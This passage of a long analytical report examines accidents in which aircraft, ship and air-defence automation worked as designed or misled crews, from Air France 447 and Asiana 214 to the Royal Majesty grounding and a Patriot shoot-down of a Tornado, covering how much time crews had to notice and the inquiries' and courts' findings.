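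According to Australian Aviation's *Aerobatics in a Jumbo*, about four and a half minutes passed between the loss of power and the recovery. The aircraft was falling for roughly half of that time, so the autopilot was still compensating for about two minutes before the fall. During those two minutes the crew could see the engine instruments, the falling airspeed and a control wheel turned well to the left. After the aircraft rolled over, they could also see three attitude indicators that agreed with each other, but they thought the indicators had failed.

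The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Code7700, a website for pilots, is harsher, calling it hard to believe that two qualified pilots could miss so many signs. It suggests that jet lag may have been to blame, which the NTSB discussed but did not name as a cause. *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a commentary from the University of Bielefeld, also criticises the crew, mainly for flying so high that the aircraft could not stay level if it lost one engine, but adds that the autopilot was not designed for those conditions.

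Two minutes is enough time to apply rudder, and pilots practise doing so for this failure, so the NTSB had good reason to criticise the captain's monitoring. But the autopilot had removed the most obvious sign of the problem. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the left.

### Comair 3272

The crew of Comair 3272 had much less time. On 9 January 1997, their Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop, was approaching Detroit in cloud at 4,000 ft with its autopilot engaged. A controller had told the crew to slow to 150 knots and then turn left. The NTSB concluded in 1998 that a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on the wings, perhaps too thin for the pilots to notice. Such ice makes a wing stall at a higher speed than usual.

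The last part of the flight went roughly as follows.

| Time from autopilot disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 s before | The controller tells the crew to turn left, and the autopilot starts to bank the aircraft |
| About 10 s before | The bank goes beyond the angle the autopilot is aiming for, and the autopilot turns the wheel to the right while the aircraft keeps rolling left |
| A few seconds before | The captain remarks on the low speed, and the crew adds power |
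| 0 s | The bank reaches 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnects as designed, and the stall warning starts |
| Within 2 s | The aircraft rolls to about 140 degrees, almost upside down |
| Within about 20 s | It hits the ground, killing all 29 people on board |

The crew could see the airspeed falling and the bank increasing, and could have seen the control wheel turning the wrong way for a left turn. But aircraft normally bank in a turn, so the attitude display would have looked unusual for only a few seconds. The stall warning did not sound before the autopilot disconnected, because the warning's designers had set it for a wing without ice. The pilots then had about two seconds before the aircraft was nearly upside down. An alert pilot might have acted on the falling speed, but nobody could have diagnosed the ice and corrected the roll in the time left after the alarm.

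The NTSB thought that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel and increased speed or made some other change in time. It could not test this on the accident flight, but the recorded wheel movement shows that the force was present. It recommended an audible warning whenever an aircraft banks or pitches beyond the limits of what its autopilot can command. Such a warning would have given the crew several more seconds on this flight.

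Setting a safe minimum speed for flight in icing conditions would have helped more, because it would have kept the aircraft away from the stall. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, for inadequate icing certification standards and for not requiring adequate minimum speeds. It also criticised the crew for flying slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted, and the airline for giving its pilots no clear minimum speed.

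### Air Algérie 5017

The same mechanism affected speed on Air Algérie flight 5017, an MD-83 operated for the airline by the Spanish company Swiftair. It crashed in Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people on board. The Malian inquiry, in which the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) took part, found that ice had probably blocked pressure sensors at the front of the engines about two minutes after the aircraft levelled off at 31,000 ft. The crew had probably not switched on the system that heats them. The false readings overstated the engines' thrust, so the automatic throttle held the thrust too low to maintain speed.

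The autopilot kept the aircraft at 31,000 ft by raising the nose as the speed fell from 290 to 200 knots over about five and a half minutes. By the formula above, the wing at 200 knots needed (290 / 200)² ≈ 2.1 times its original lift coefficient to carry the same weight. The aircraft stalled, and the autopilot disconnected about 20 seconds later. The aircraft rolled left and dived, and the recorded data show no attempt to recover from the stall.

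This crew had the longest warning of the four. Displays in front of both pilots showed the airspeed falling by 90 knots as the nose rose. Nobody knows whether the pilots noticed, because the cockpit voice recording was unusable.

On 28 September 2026, a Paris criminal court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the court fined the company €225,000, the maximum, as prosecutors had requested at the trial in March.

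### Air France 447, second by second

Air France 447 was cruising at 35,000 ft when its autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The less experienced one was flying from the right seat, and the other was monitoring from the left.

An Airbus A330 calculates its airspeed from three pitot probes, heated tubes that face forward and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Its computers compare the three results and reject one if it differs too much from the others. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject those as well. In some clouds, ice crystals collect in a probe faster than the heater can clear them, usually for a minute or two. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) concludes that this probably happened to Flight 447. It reconstructs the rest of the events from recorders recovered from the sea floor in 2011.

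| Time from autopilot disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects with an alarm, flight controls change mode, aircraft banks 8 degrees to the right | Right-seat pilot takes over and moves his stick left and back |
| 3 s | Guidance bars disappear from the flight displays, and the automatic throttle disconnects at about the same time | |
| 5–8 s | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly | Left-seat pilot asks what it is |
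| 11 s | | Left-seat pilot says they have lost the speeds, then reads out warning messages |
| 21 s | Guidance bars return in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 ft per minute | Left-seat pilot notices the climb and tells his colleague to descend |
| 31 s | Left airspeed display recovers, showing 223 knots | Right-seat pilot lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 46 s | Continuous stall warning begins | Right-seat pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
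| About 1 min | All three airspeeds agree at 185 knots, and the aircraft peaks near 38,000 ft | Right-seat pilot keeps pulling back |
| 1 min 37 s | Aircraft is falling at about 10,000 ft per minute | Captain returns |
| 1 min 40 s | Stall warning stops after 54 s, because measured speeds are too low | |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea | |

Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles of attack in which it can fly safely. The crew never said that the aircraft had stalled.

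### What the aircraft did by design

Normally, the A330's flight-control computers stop it from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers rejected the airspeed data, they switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection. The controls still behaved almost normally in pitch but responded more directly in roll. The right-seat pilot was soon moving his stick from side to side, nearly to its limits, while pulling back.

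The crew had a screen that lists faults and often the actions to take. Several computers had detected the airspeed problem, but no message identified it. The screen instead showed a constantly changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic throttle. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

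The lack of a message naming the cause cannot fully explain the pilots' response, because the left-seat pilot said within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds. But neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, whose first steps are to set a known nose angle and thrust from memory. The BEA thought the many messages made a simple failure look complicated. A single message naming the cause could have shown the pilots that the other faults followed from it.

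The guidance bars, which pilots call flight directors, show where to point the nose. They disappeared when the computers lost valid airspeeds, but nobody had switched them off, so they came back whenever two speeds agreed, which happened four times in the first 42 seconds. By the second return, they were showing how to hold a rate of climb instead of the cruising altitude, and when the continuous stall warning began, they indicated that the nose should go slightly up. The BEA thought the right-seat pilot may have followed them, but his stick movements do not prove it.

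The stall warning had a worse flaw, which was that it could go silent in a deep stall. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work, so to prevent false alarms, the designers made the system ignore them if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings could become valid again and restart the warning. If he then raised the nose, the warning could stop. At least twice, he responded to the warning by pulling back. This design did not help cause the stall, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But it made the stall harder to recognise afterwards, especially for the captain, who had not seen how it began.

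As the pilot held the nose up, the movable tailplane automatically shifted from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight. A flight-control mode for extreme attitudes would have stopped this adjustment. But with all the airspeed readings rejected, only the aircraft's attitude could have triggered that mode, and it never became extreme enough.

### What the crew did wrong

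The BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection without the right-seat pilot's control movements. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. The pilot's inputs therefore caused the climb, during which he raised the nose to 11 degrees and later to 16, compared with 2.5 degrees in cruise.

His first pull is fairly easy to explain. He was startled, he had a real bank to correct, and the blocked probes had made his altimeter read about 330 ft too low. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. It considered several possibilities, including that the roll took all his attention and that he wanted to climb out of the cloud, which he had talked about earlier. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said so and reduced thrust to idle.

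His colleague noticed the climb within about half a minute and asked for a descent, but did not give a nose angle or check that the aircraft had stopped climbing. He went back to looking for the fault and calling the captain. It was dark, and on this aircraft one pilot cannot easily see the other's stick movements. He also switched the source of the right-hand speed display just as the original source was about to recover, so the right-seat pilot, who was flying, kept seeing a wrong speed. Later the colleague briefly took control without saying so, and the right-seat pilot took it back.

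### How much time they had

How much time the crew had depended largely on what they did with the controls. The bad airspeed data lasted at most 61 seconds on any display, and holding a steady nose angle and suitable thrust would have got them through it. They could not have left the controls alone indefinitely, because the automatic throttle had left the thrust a little too low for level flight. But the aircraft would have lost speed slowly, giving them far more time than the climb did.

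With the climb, the crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Sources disagree about how long they then had to recover. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late when the captain returned, with the aircraft descending through about 35,000 ft. The Paris court of appeal's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), cites experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at that height. On either view, the crew had at least several tens of seconds of stall warning in which firmly lowering the nose could have recovered the aircraft.

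In those seconds they could feel the aircraft shaking and see their nose angle, altitude and rate of climb. From about one minute, they also had three airspeeds that agreed. They had no display of the angle of attack, and the usual stall mark on the speed scale had gone, so the spoken warning was the only clear sign of a stall. Unlike the Comair crew, they had time to act if they recognised the situation, but they first had to decide which signs to believe.

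### The case for blaming training

Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The autopilot almost always flies the aircraft in cruise, so these pilots had never learned to fly it by hand there, whereas Bainbridge wrote about skills that fade. At 35,000 ft, an angle of attack only about 1.5 degrees above normal sets off the stall warning, so pulling back in a way that would be acceptable near the ground can cause a stall within seconds.

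Both pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew the exercise was coming, and it gave them differing airspeeds without the long list of fault messages. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 ft, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The right-seat pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose, which resembled a response taught for low altitude. The BEA noted that the stall procedure for take-off includes an angle of about 12.5 degrees.

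Other crews rarely used the procedure when they met the same failure, which is the strongest evidence that the problem went beyond two weak pilots. But those crews recovered, so the gap in training does not by itself explain why this flight ended in a stall. Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to high-altitude flight, including real cases, and every pilot learns early that lowering the nose ends a stall. The BEA replied, in effect, that this knowledge is not enough if a pilot has to recall it while startled and doubting the warning. Researchers can test that claim better by surprising pilots in experiments than by studying one accident.

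Training is also a limited remedy because, as the BEA acknowledged, airspeed readings can fail in more ways than any simulator course can cover. The BEA recommended training in high-altitude handling, stalls and surprise, and asked regulators to review the flight directors, the 60-knot logic and the lack of a message for blocked probes. Recommending both seems right, because better training would have made a correct response more likely and the design changes would have left the crew less to work out.

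### The criminal case

French courts reached different decisions about whether Airbus and Air France were responsible. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, another court sent both companies to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted them in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the trial court found some errors of imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" between them and the accident.

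Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The court held that their negligence had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths, and it rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident.

The court held that a message in the first seconds of the failure explaining its cause would have let the crew respond properly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents in which three probes were blocked. It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident, for informing airlines too slowly and for underestimating the severity of losing airspeed data. It faulted Air France for inadequate training and for making too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in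 2008 and 2009.

The court went further than the BEA, whose task is to improve safety, not to assign blame. The BEA treated the missing message as one of several factors and asked regulators to study adding one, but it did not claim that such a message would have saved the flight. Nobody can test that now, and the quick remark about the lost speeds gives some reason to doubt it. The evidence on training is firmer, because records show what the pilots had and had not practised.

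In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the verdict. Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus pointed to the earlier dismissal and acquittal, and said it would ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, to review the legal questions.

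## Mode changes that crews did not notice

The crews of Asiana 214, Turkish Airlines 1951 and the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not know that an automatic system had switched to a mode in which it no longer did what they relied on it to do. The pilots of Air France 447, by contrast, knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected, because an alarm sounded.

| | Asiana 214 | Turkish Airlines 1951 | Royal Majesty |
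|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew thought the automation was doing | Holding the approach speed of 137 knots | Holding the speed the crew had selected | Fixing the ship's position by satellite |
| Actual mode | HOLD, which leaves the thrust levers where the pilot puts them | Landing mode, which keeps the engines at idle | Dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed |
| Sign of the change | The word HOLD on the mode display | The word RETARD on both pilots' displays | A one-second chirp, then the letters SOL and DR on a small screen behind the main console |
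| How long the mismatch lasted | Between half a minute and two minutes | About 100 seconds before the stall warning | About 33½ hours |

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing. The weather was good, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn't Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that the pilot flying was not used to landing without it and found the approach very stressful.

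The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the autothrottle, the 777's automatic throttle, stopped controlling the speed. The aircraft was too high 5 nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set on the control panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot stopped the climb by disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle.

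Moving the levers by hand in this mode switched the autothrottle to HOLD. Boeing designed HOLD to give pilots more control, so the autothrottle does not move the levers or control airspeed. The pilot had in effect taken over the thrust, but he thought he had only made a correction, and none of the three pilots noticed the word HOLD. He then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle.

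The pilot's mistake was easier to make because a protection system keeps the 777 from flying too slowly in most modes. Claims Journal explains that this system is inactive under some combinations of autopilot and autothrottle settings, including the one on this flight. Like the MD-88 pilot who cancelled his own altitude capture, he lost a protection through an action he took for another reason.

The crew also narrowly missed a chance to restore speed control. The pilot asked for his flight director to be off. Some crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. According to NTSB slides, having both off at once would have put the autothrottle into a mode that controlled airspeed, but on this approach at least one was always on.

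In the following account of the rest of the approach, the times come from AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), and the final speed comes from Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*.

| Point in the approach | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 ft | Speed falls through the correct 137 knots, with the engines at idle |
| About 200 ft | Crew realises that the aircraft is too slow and too low |
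| 7 s before impact | A pilot calls for more power |
| About 4 s before | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |
| 3 s before | Speed is 103 knots |
| 1.5 s before | A pilot calls for a go-around, meaning that the crew should abandon the landing and climb |
| Impact | Speed is 106 knots |

At 500 ft, the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path and its speed was exactly right. Pilots usually check these two things, but the Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive because the speed was falling and was correct only for a moment. The aircraft was descending at about 1,200 ft per minute instead of the 700 it needed, and the thrust levers were still at idle. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have gone around for either the descent rate or the idle thrust.

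At that rate of descent, the crew had about 25 seconds left at 500 ft and about 10 seconds at 200 ft. They began the go-around below 100 ft, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

According to the NTSB's probable cause finding, the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot unintentionally deactivated speed control, and the crew monitored airspeed inadequately and delayed the go-around. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the complex autothrottle and autopilot, which made a mode error more likely.

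Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to maintain airspeed but said they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to do so, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Boeing replied that the pilots' actions and departures from procedure had put the autothrottle into a mode that did not maintain airspeed, AIN reports. Both companies are right about the facts, because the pilot did cause the mode change, but the design made it easy to do so without knowing.

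### Turkish Airlines 1951

The crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 did not select the mode that slowed their aircraft. On 25 February 2009, the Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the loss of speed to the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a signal off the ground. The left altimeter read −8 ft while the aircraft was still high in the air.

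The 737's autothrottle has a landing mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. It switches to this mode when the radio height is below 27 ft, the flaps are extended far enough, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither levelling off at a selected altitude nor holding one. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter. At 2,000 ft the crew told the autopilot to descend, which met the last remaining condition, and the thrust levers moved to idle.

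Meanwhile the autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which gave correct readings. Like the autopilot on Air Algérie 5017, it raised the nose as the speed fell, which kept this aircraft on the path to the runway.

| Time from stall warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 100 s before | RETARD appears and the thrust levers move to idle |
| 61 s before | Aircraft reaches the correct path at about 1,300 ft and 169 knots |
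| 37 s before | Crew extends the flaps for landing at about 900 ft |
| 24 s before | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots at about 750 ft |
| 9 s before | Speed reaches 126 knots, and the frame of the speed display turns amber and flashes |
| 0 s | Control column shakes at about 460 ft |
| 9 s after | Crew applies full thrust, but the aircraft has already stalled |
| About 15 s after | Aircraft hits the ground |

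The idle thrust looked normal for about the first 75 seconds because the aircraft had to descend and slow down at the same time. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway so late that it was above the correct path. To notice the problem from the levers, the pilots would have had to see that the levers did not move forward again when they should have, which the Dutch Safety Board thought would have been very difficult.

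The last 24 seconds are harder to explain, because the speed was visibly too low by then. The captain was training the first officer, and both were going through a landing checklist they should already have finished. The third pilot was there to catch what the others missed, but the captain had asked him to warn the cabin crew about the landing.

The crew knew something was wrong with the altimeter. It had set off false landing-gear warnings, and the third pilot mentioned the failure more than a minute before the stall warning. But nothing in their manuals or training explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. The manuals implied that the right-hand systems were in control when the right autopilot was engaged. A Boeing guide advised against using the autothrottle for landing with a failed radio altimeter, but crews consulted it before a flight, for faults they already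 knew about.

### A harder case for "working as designed"

On Air France 447, the computers detected that the airspeeds were unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the altimeter labelled its false height as usable, so the autothrottle kept operating. When investigators tested that type of autothrottle, it responded to such readings as its designers had intended, so it worked as designed by the definition used here. The altimeter did not, and investigators never found out why it failed.

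The accident began with a malfunction if the altimeter counts as part of the automation. But the aircraft had a second altimeter showing the correct height, and the autothrottle's specification did not require it to compare the two. A reading of −8 ft should also have been impossible, because a 737's altimeters should show between −2 and −6 ft when it is on the ground. So the design was at fault, even though the autothrottle followed it. The later Boeing 737 MAX accidents also involved automation that acted on a single false sensor reading.

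Boeing had already developed software that blocked the landing mode if the two altimeters differed by more than 20 ft, and had installed it in new aircraft from 2006. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it because they had another manufacturer's autothrottle. The new software did not always work. Investigators found that some versions of the newer autothrottle used heights that the altimeter had labelled as unusable, although they were designed not to. A false height could therefore cause the same loss of thrust through a design flaw on some 737s and a malfunction on others.

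Boeing's safety board had discussed two similar events in 2004, at 2,100 ft and 1,200 ft. It concluded they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and said Boeing should have told pilots about the fault. Even a short notice could have helped this crew, who had identified the failed altimeter but did not know how the failure would affect the aircraft.

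### Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure.

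Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, as its manufacturer Raytheon intended. It estimated the ship's position from the last known position and readings from the compass and speed log. This method did not correct for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and showed SOL, meaning it had no satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

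Nothing changed at the main console. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to check for that mark. The company expected a receiver without satellite signals to send blank positions. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates, and the radar display showed the ship on its planned route.

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which worked by comparing the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate:

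*alarm sounds if the distance between the receiver's position and the autopilot's estimate > 200 m*

The autopilot estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log as the receiver. When the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm stayed silent however far the ship drifted. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of signal, and the officers had come to rely on it instead of checking the receiver. The receiver also had a separate output for a loud external alarm, but nobody had connected it.

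The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same GPS receiver. They could have checked it against Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system that used stations on land. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in 33½ hours, an average of half a knot, so it would have been about 3 miles off after six hours. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the two systems to agree within a mile, so a careful comparison on the first evening would probably have revealed the error, with more than a day left to correct it.

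The chief officer said he compared the systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions only about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the expected drift of about 14 miles by then, and investigators found no sign that Loran-C had been faulty. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

On the second evening the crew missed several more signs. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at about the expected time and place and assumed it was the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the next buoy, but told the master he had. He took no action when lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead.

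The ship also had a depth alarm, but someone had left it at the zero setting used in harbour. At its normal 3 m setting, it might have warned the second officer 40 minutes before the grounding. The ship veered suddenly at about 22:20 and ran aground five minutes later.

### Too little time and too little notice

The pilots of Comair 3272 had two seconds, which was not enough to correct the roll even if they understood it at once. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day and needed only a few minutes to change course, but they had too little warning, because no alarm made them look at the receiver and the main console showed nothing wrong.

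The timing condition measures the time budget from the first usable sign, so a lack of notice can also leave too little time. The ship's officers had about 33 hours if the letters DR count as a usable sign, about 45 minutes if the first usable sign was the missing buoy in the shipping lanes, and less than five minutes if only the sudden turn counts. In those last minutes, the master recognised the danger and ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

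The aircraft crews had far less time, but their accidents also began with a mode change they did not notice. Asiana's crew could still have gone around at 500 ft if they had noticed the idle thrust. When they called for power, they had seven seconds left, too few for the aircraft to recover. On Turkish Airlines 1951, an alarm when the aircraft slowed to its selected speed would have sounded 24 seconds before the stall warning, and one when the speed display turned amber would have sounded nine seconds before it.

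The distinction affects which remedy to choose. The officers of the Royal Majesty needed a loud alarm that continued until someone acknowledged it, and an autopilot that compared independent receivers. The NTSB recommended both. Slowing the ship would not have helped, because it would have drifted for longer. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and regulators assess an audible warning for low speed, since the flashing frame had not caught the pilots' attention. It also cited studies that found pilots do not actively look at mode displays. A larger or brighter mode label would therefore probably help less than a sound.

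Audible alarms have drawbacks too, and Norman warned against giving every problem a separate one. A low-speed warning avoids much of this difficulty because it works for many different faults. It would have sounded on both aircraft, although only one had a false altimeter reading.

### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

A reasonable objection is that competent crews would have caught all three problems. Pilots are supposed to watch their speed on approach, whatever the autothrottle is doing, and ship's officers are supposed to check their position by more than one method. James Albright, who writes for pilots, says in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* (2016) that the Dutch investigators blamed Boeing's design and treated the crew "as if they were bystanders to the crash". Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complains that the NTSB concentrated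 on the Royal Majesty's automation and almost ignored basic seamanship.

Both criticisms overstate what the investigators left out. The Dutch Safety Board listed the failure to monitor speed and the incorrect stall recovery among the causes, and said the captain should have gone around at 1,000 ft. The NTSB named the second officer's failure to act in its statement of probable cause, and devoted much of its analysis to poor watchkeeping. But the critics are right that crews could have seen something was wrong without understanding the automation. The Asiana and Turkish pilots could have read their airspeed, and the second officer could have set his radar to a longer range and seen Nantucket.

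The best evidence for the objection is how other crews coped. On the two days before the Amsterdam accident, the same aircraft had the same problem, and both crews disconnected the autothrottle and continued safely. Four more crews who reported similar events after the accident also landed safely. Boeing was therefore right that pilots could usually handle the fault. But the four later flights were already stable on the correct path, so idle thrust and falling speed would have been easier to recognise as abnormal. Some of those pilots may also have heard about the accident.

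Three pilots missed the change on each aircraft, and three officers and a master missed it on the ship. This is weak evidence that nobody could have been expected to notice, because investigators study the cases in which everyone missed it. The people involved were also not independent checks on each other, since the ship's officers all trusted the same map and the Turkish pilots were all busy with the same late checklist. Adding another person who shares the same display and workload may therefore add less protection than it seems to.

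The objection is strongest for the Royal Majesty, whose officers had many hours and several independent ways to check their position. It is also strong for Asiana 214, whose crew continued an approach that their own rules required them to abandon. It is weaker for the first 75 seconds of the Turkish approach, when the speed was what the pilots expected, but it applies to the 24 seconds after that. Better monitoring would probably have prevented all three accidents. That does not make the designs acceptable, because a manufacturer that relies on monitoring has to allow for crews that are sometimes tired, busy or misled.

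The crew of the Turkish flight also had to do more than monitor once the stall warning began. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward within a second, but the captain then took control, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still in landing mode, so it pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle about two seconds later, but nobody pushed the levers forward again for another six seconds. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft could have kept flying if the crew had immediately applied full thrust and lowered the nose. To keep full thrust, they would have had to hold the levers forward or disconnect the autothrottle.

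## Air-defence engagements and their inquiries

The pilots of Asiana 214 and the officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice that a machine had stopped doing something. People who supervise an automatic air-defence system can face the opposite problem, because the machine may fire a missile unless they stop it. US forces have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft with two such systems, the Army's land-based Patriot, which is used against aircraft and missiles, and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. In most of these cases the system worked as specified.

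### How an engagement runs

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object and a computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The system then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria. It also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its equipment may be broken or lack the right codes. The decision to fire comes next, and operators can still abort the missile after launch.

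According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Operators therefore start from a classification the machine has already made. How much they then have to do depends on the mode, and Kahn and colleagues found that the two systems have closely equivalent modes.

| What the system does | Patriot | Aegis | What the operator must do |
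|---|---|---|---|
| Shows tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decide what each track is |
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine | Check the result |
| Picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Order each launch |
| Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Stop a wrong launch in time |

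Semi-automatic and automatic engagement are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes a Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode as "trading control to the computer".

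Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode reverses the effect of doing nothing. In semi-automatic mode, a confused operator who does nothing spares a friendly aircraft but lets a real missile through. In automatic mode, the system fires at either one unless the operator intervenes. If the system has misclassified a friendly aircraft, the operator's time to veto runs from the first usable sign of the error to the last moment when an abort still works. If every display shows a hostile missile, there may be no such sign.

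The Army had good reasons to want an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley, who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for its semi-automatic mode. Failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

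Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. Yet its automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use this mode. The Army's attitude changed after units used the mode against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

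### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. One of them had just begun to descend from about 18,000 ft when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, received no answer and fired, killing both airmen aboard.

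The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq more closely.

Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for flying without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition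 aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

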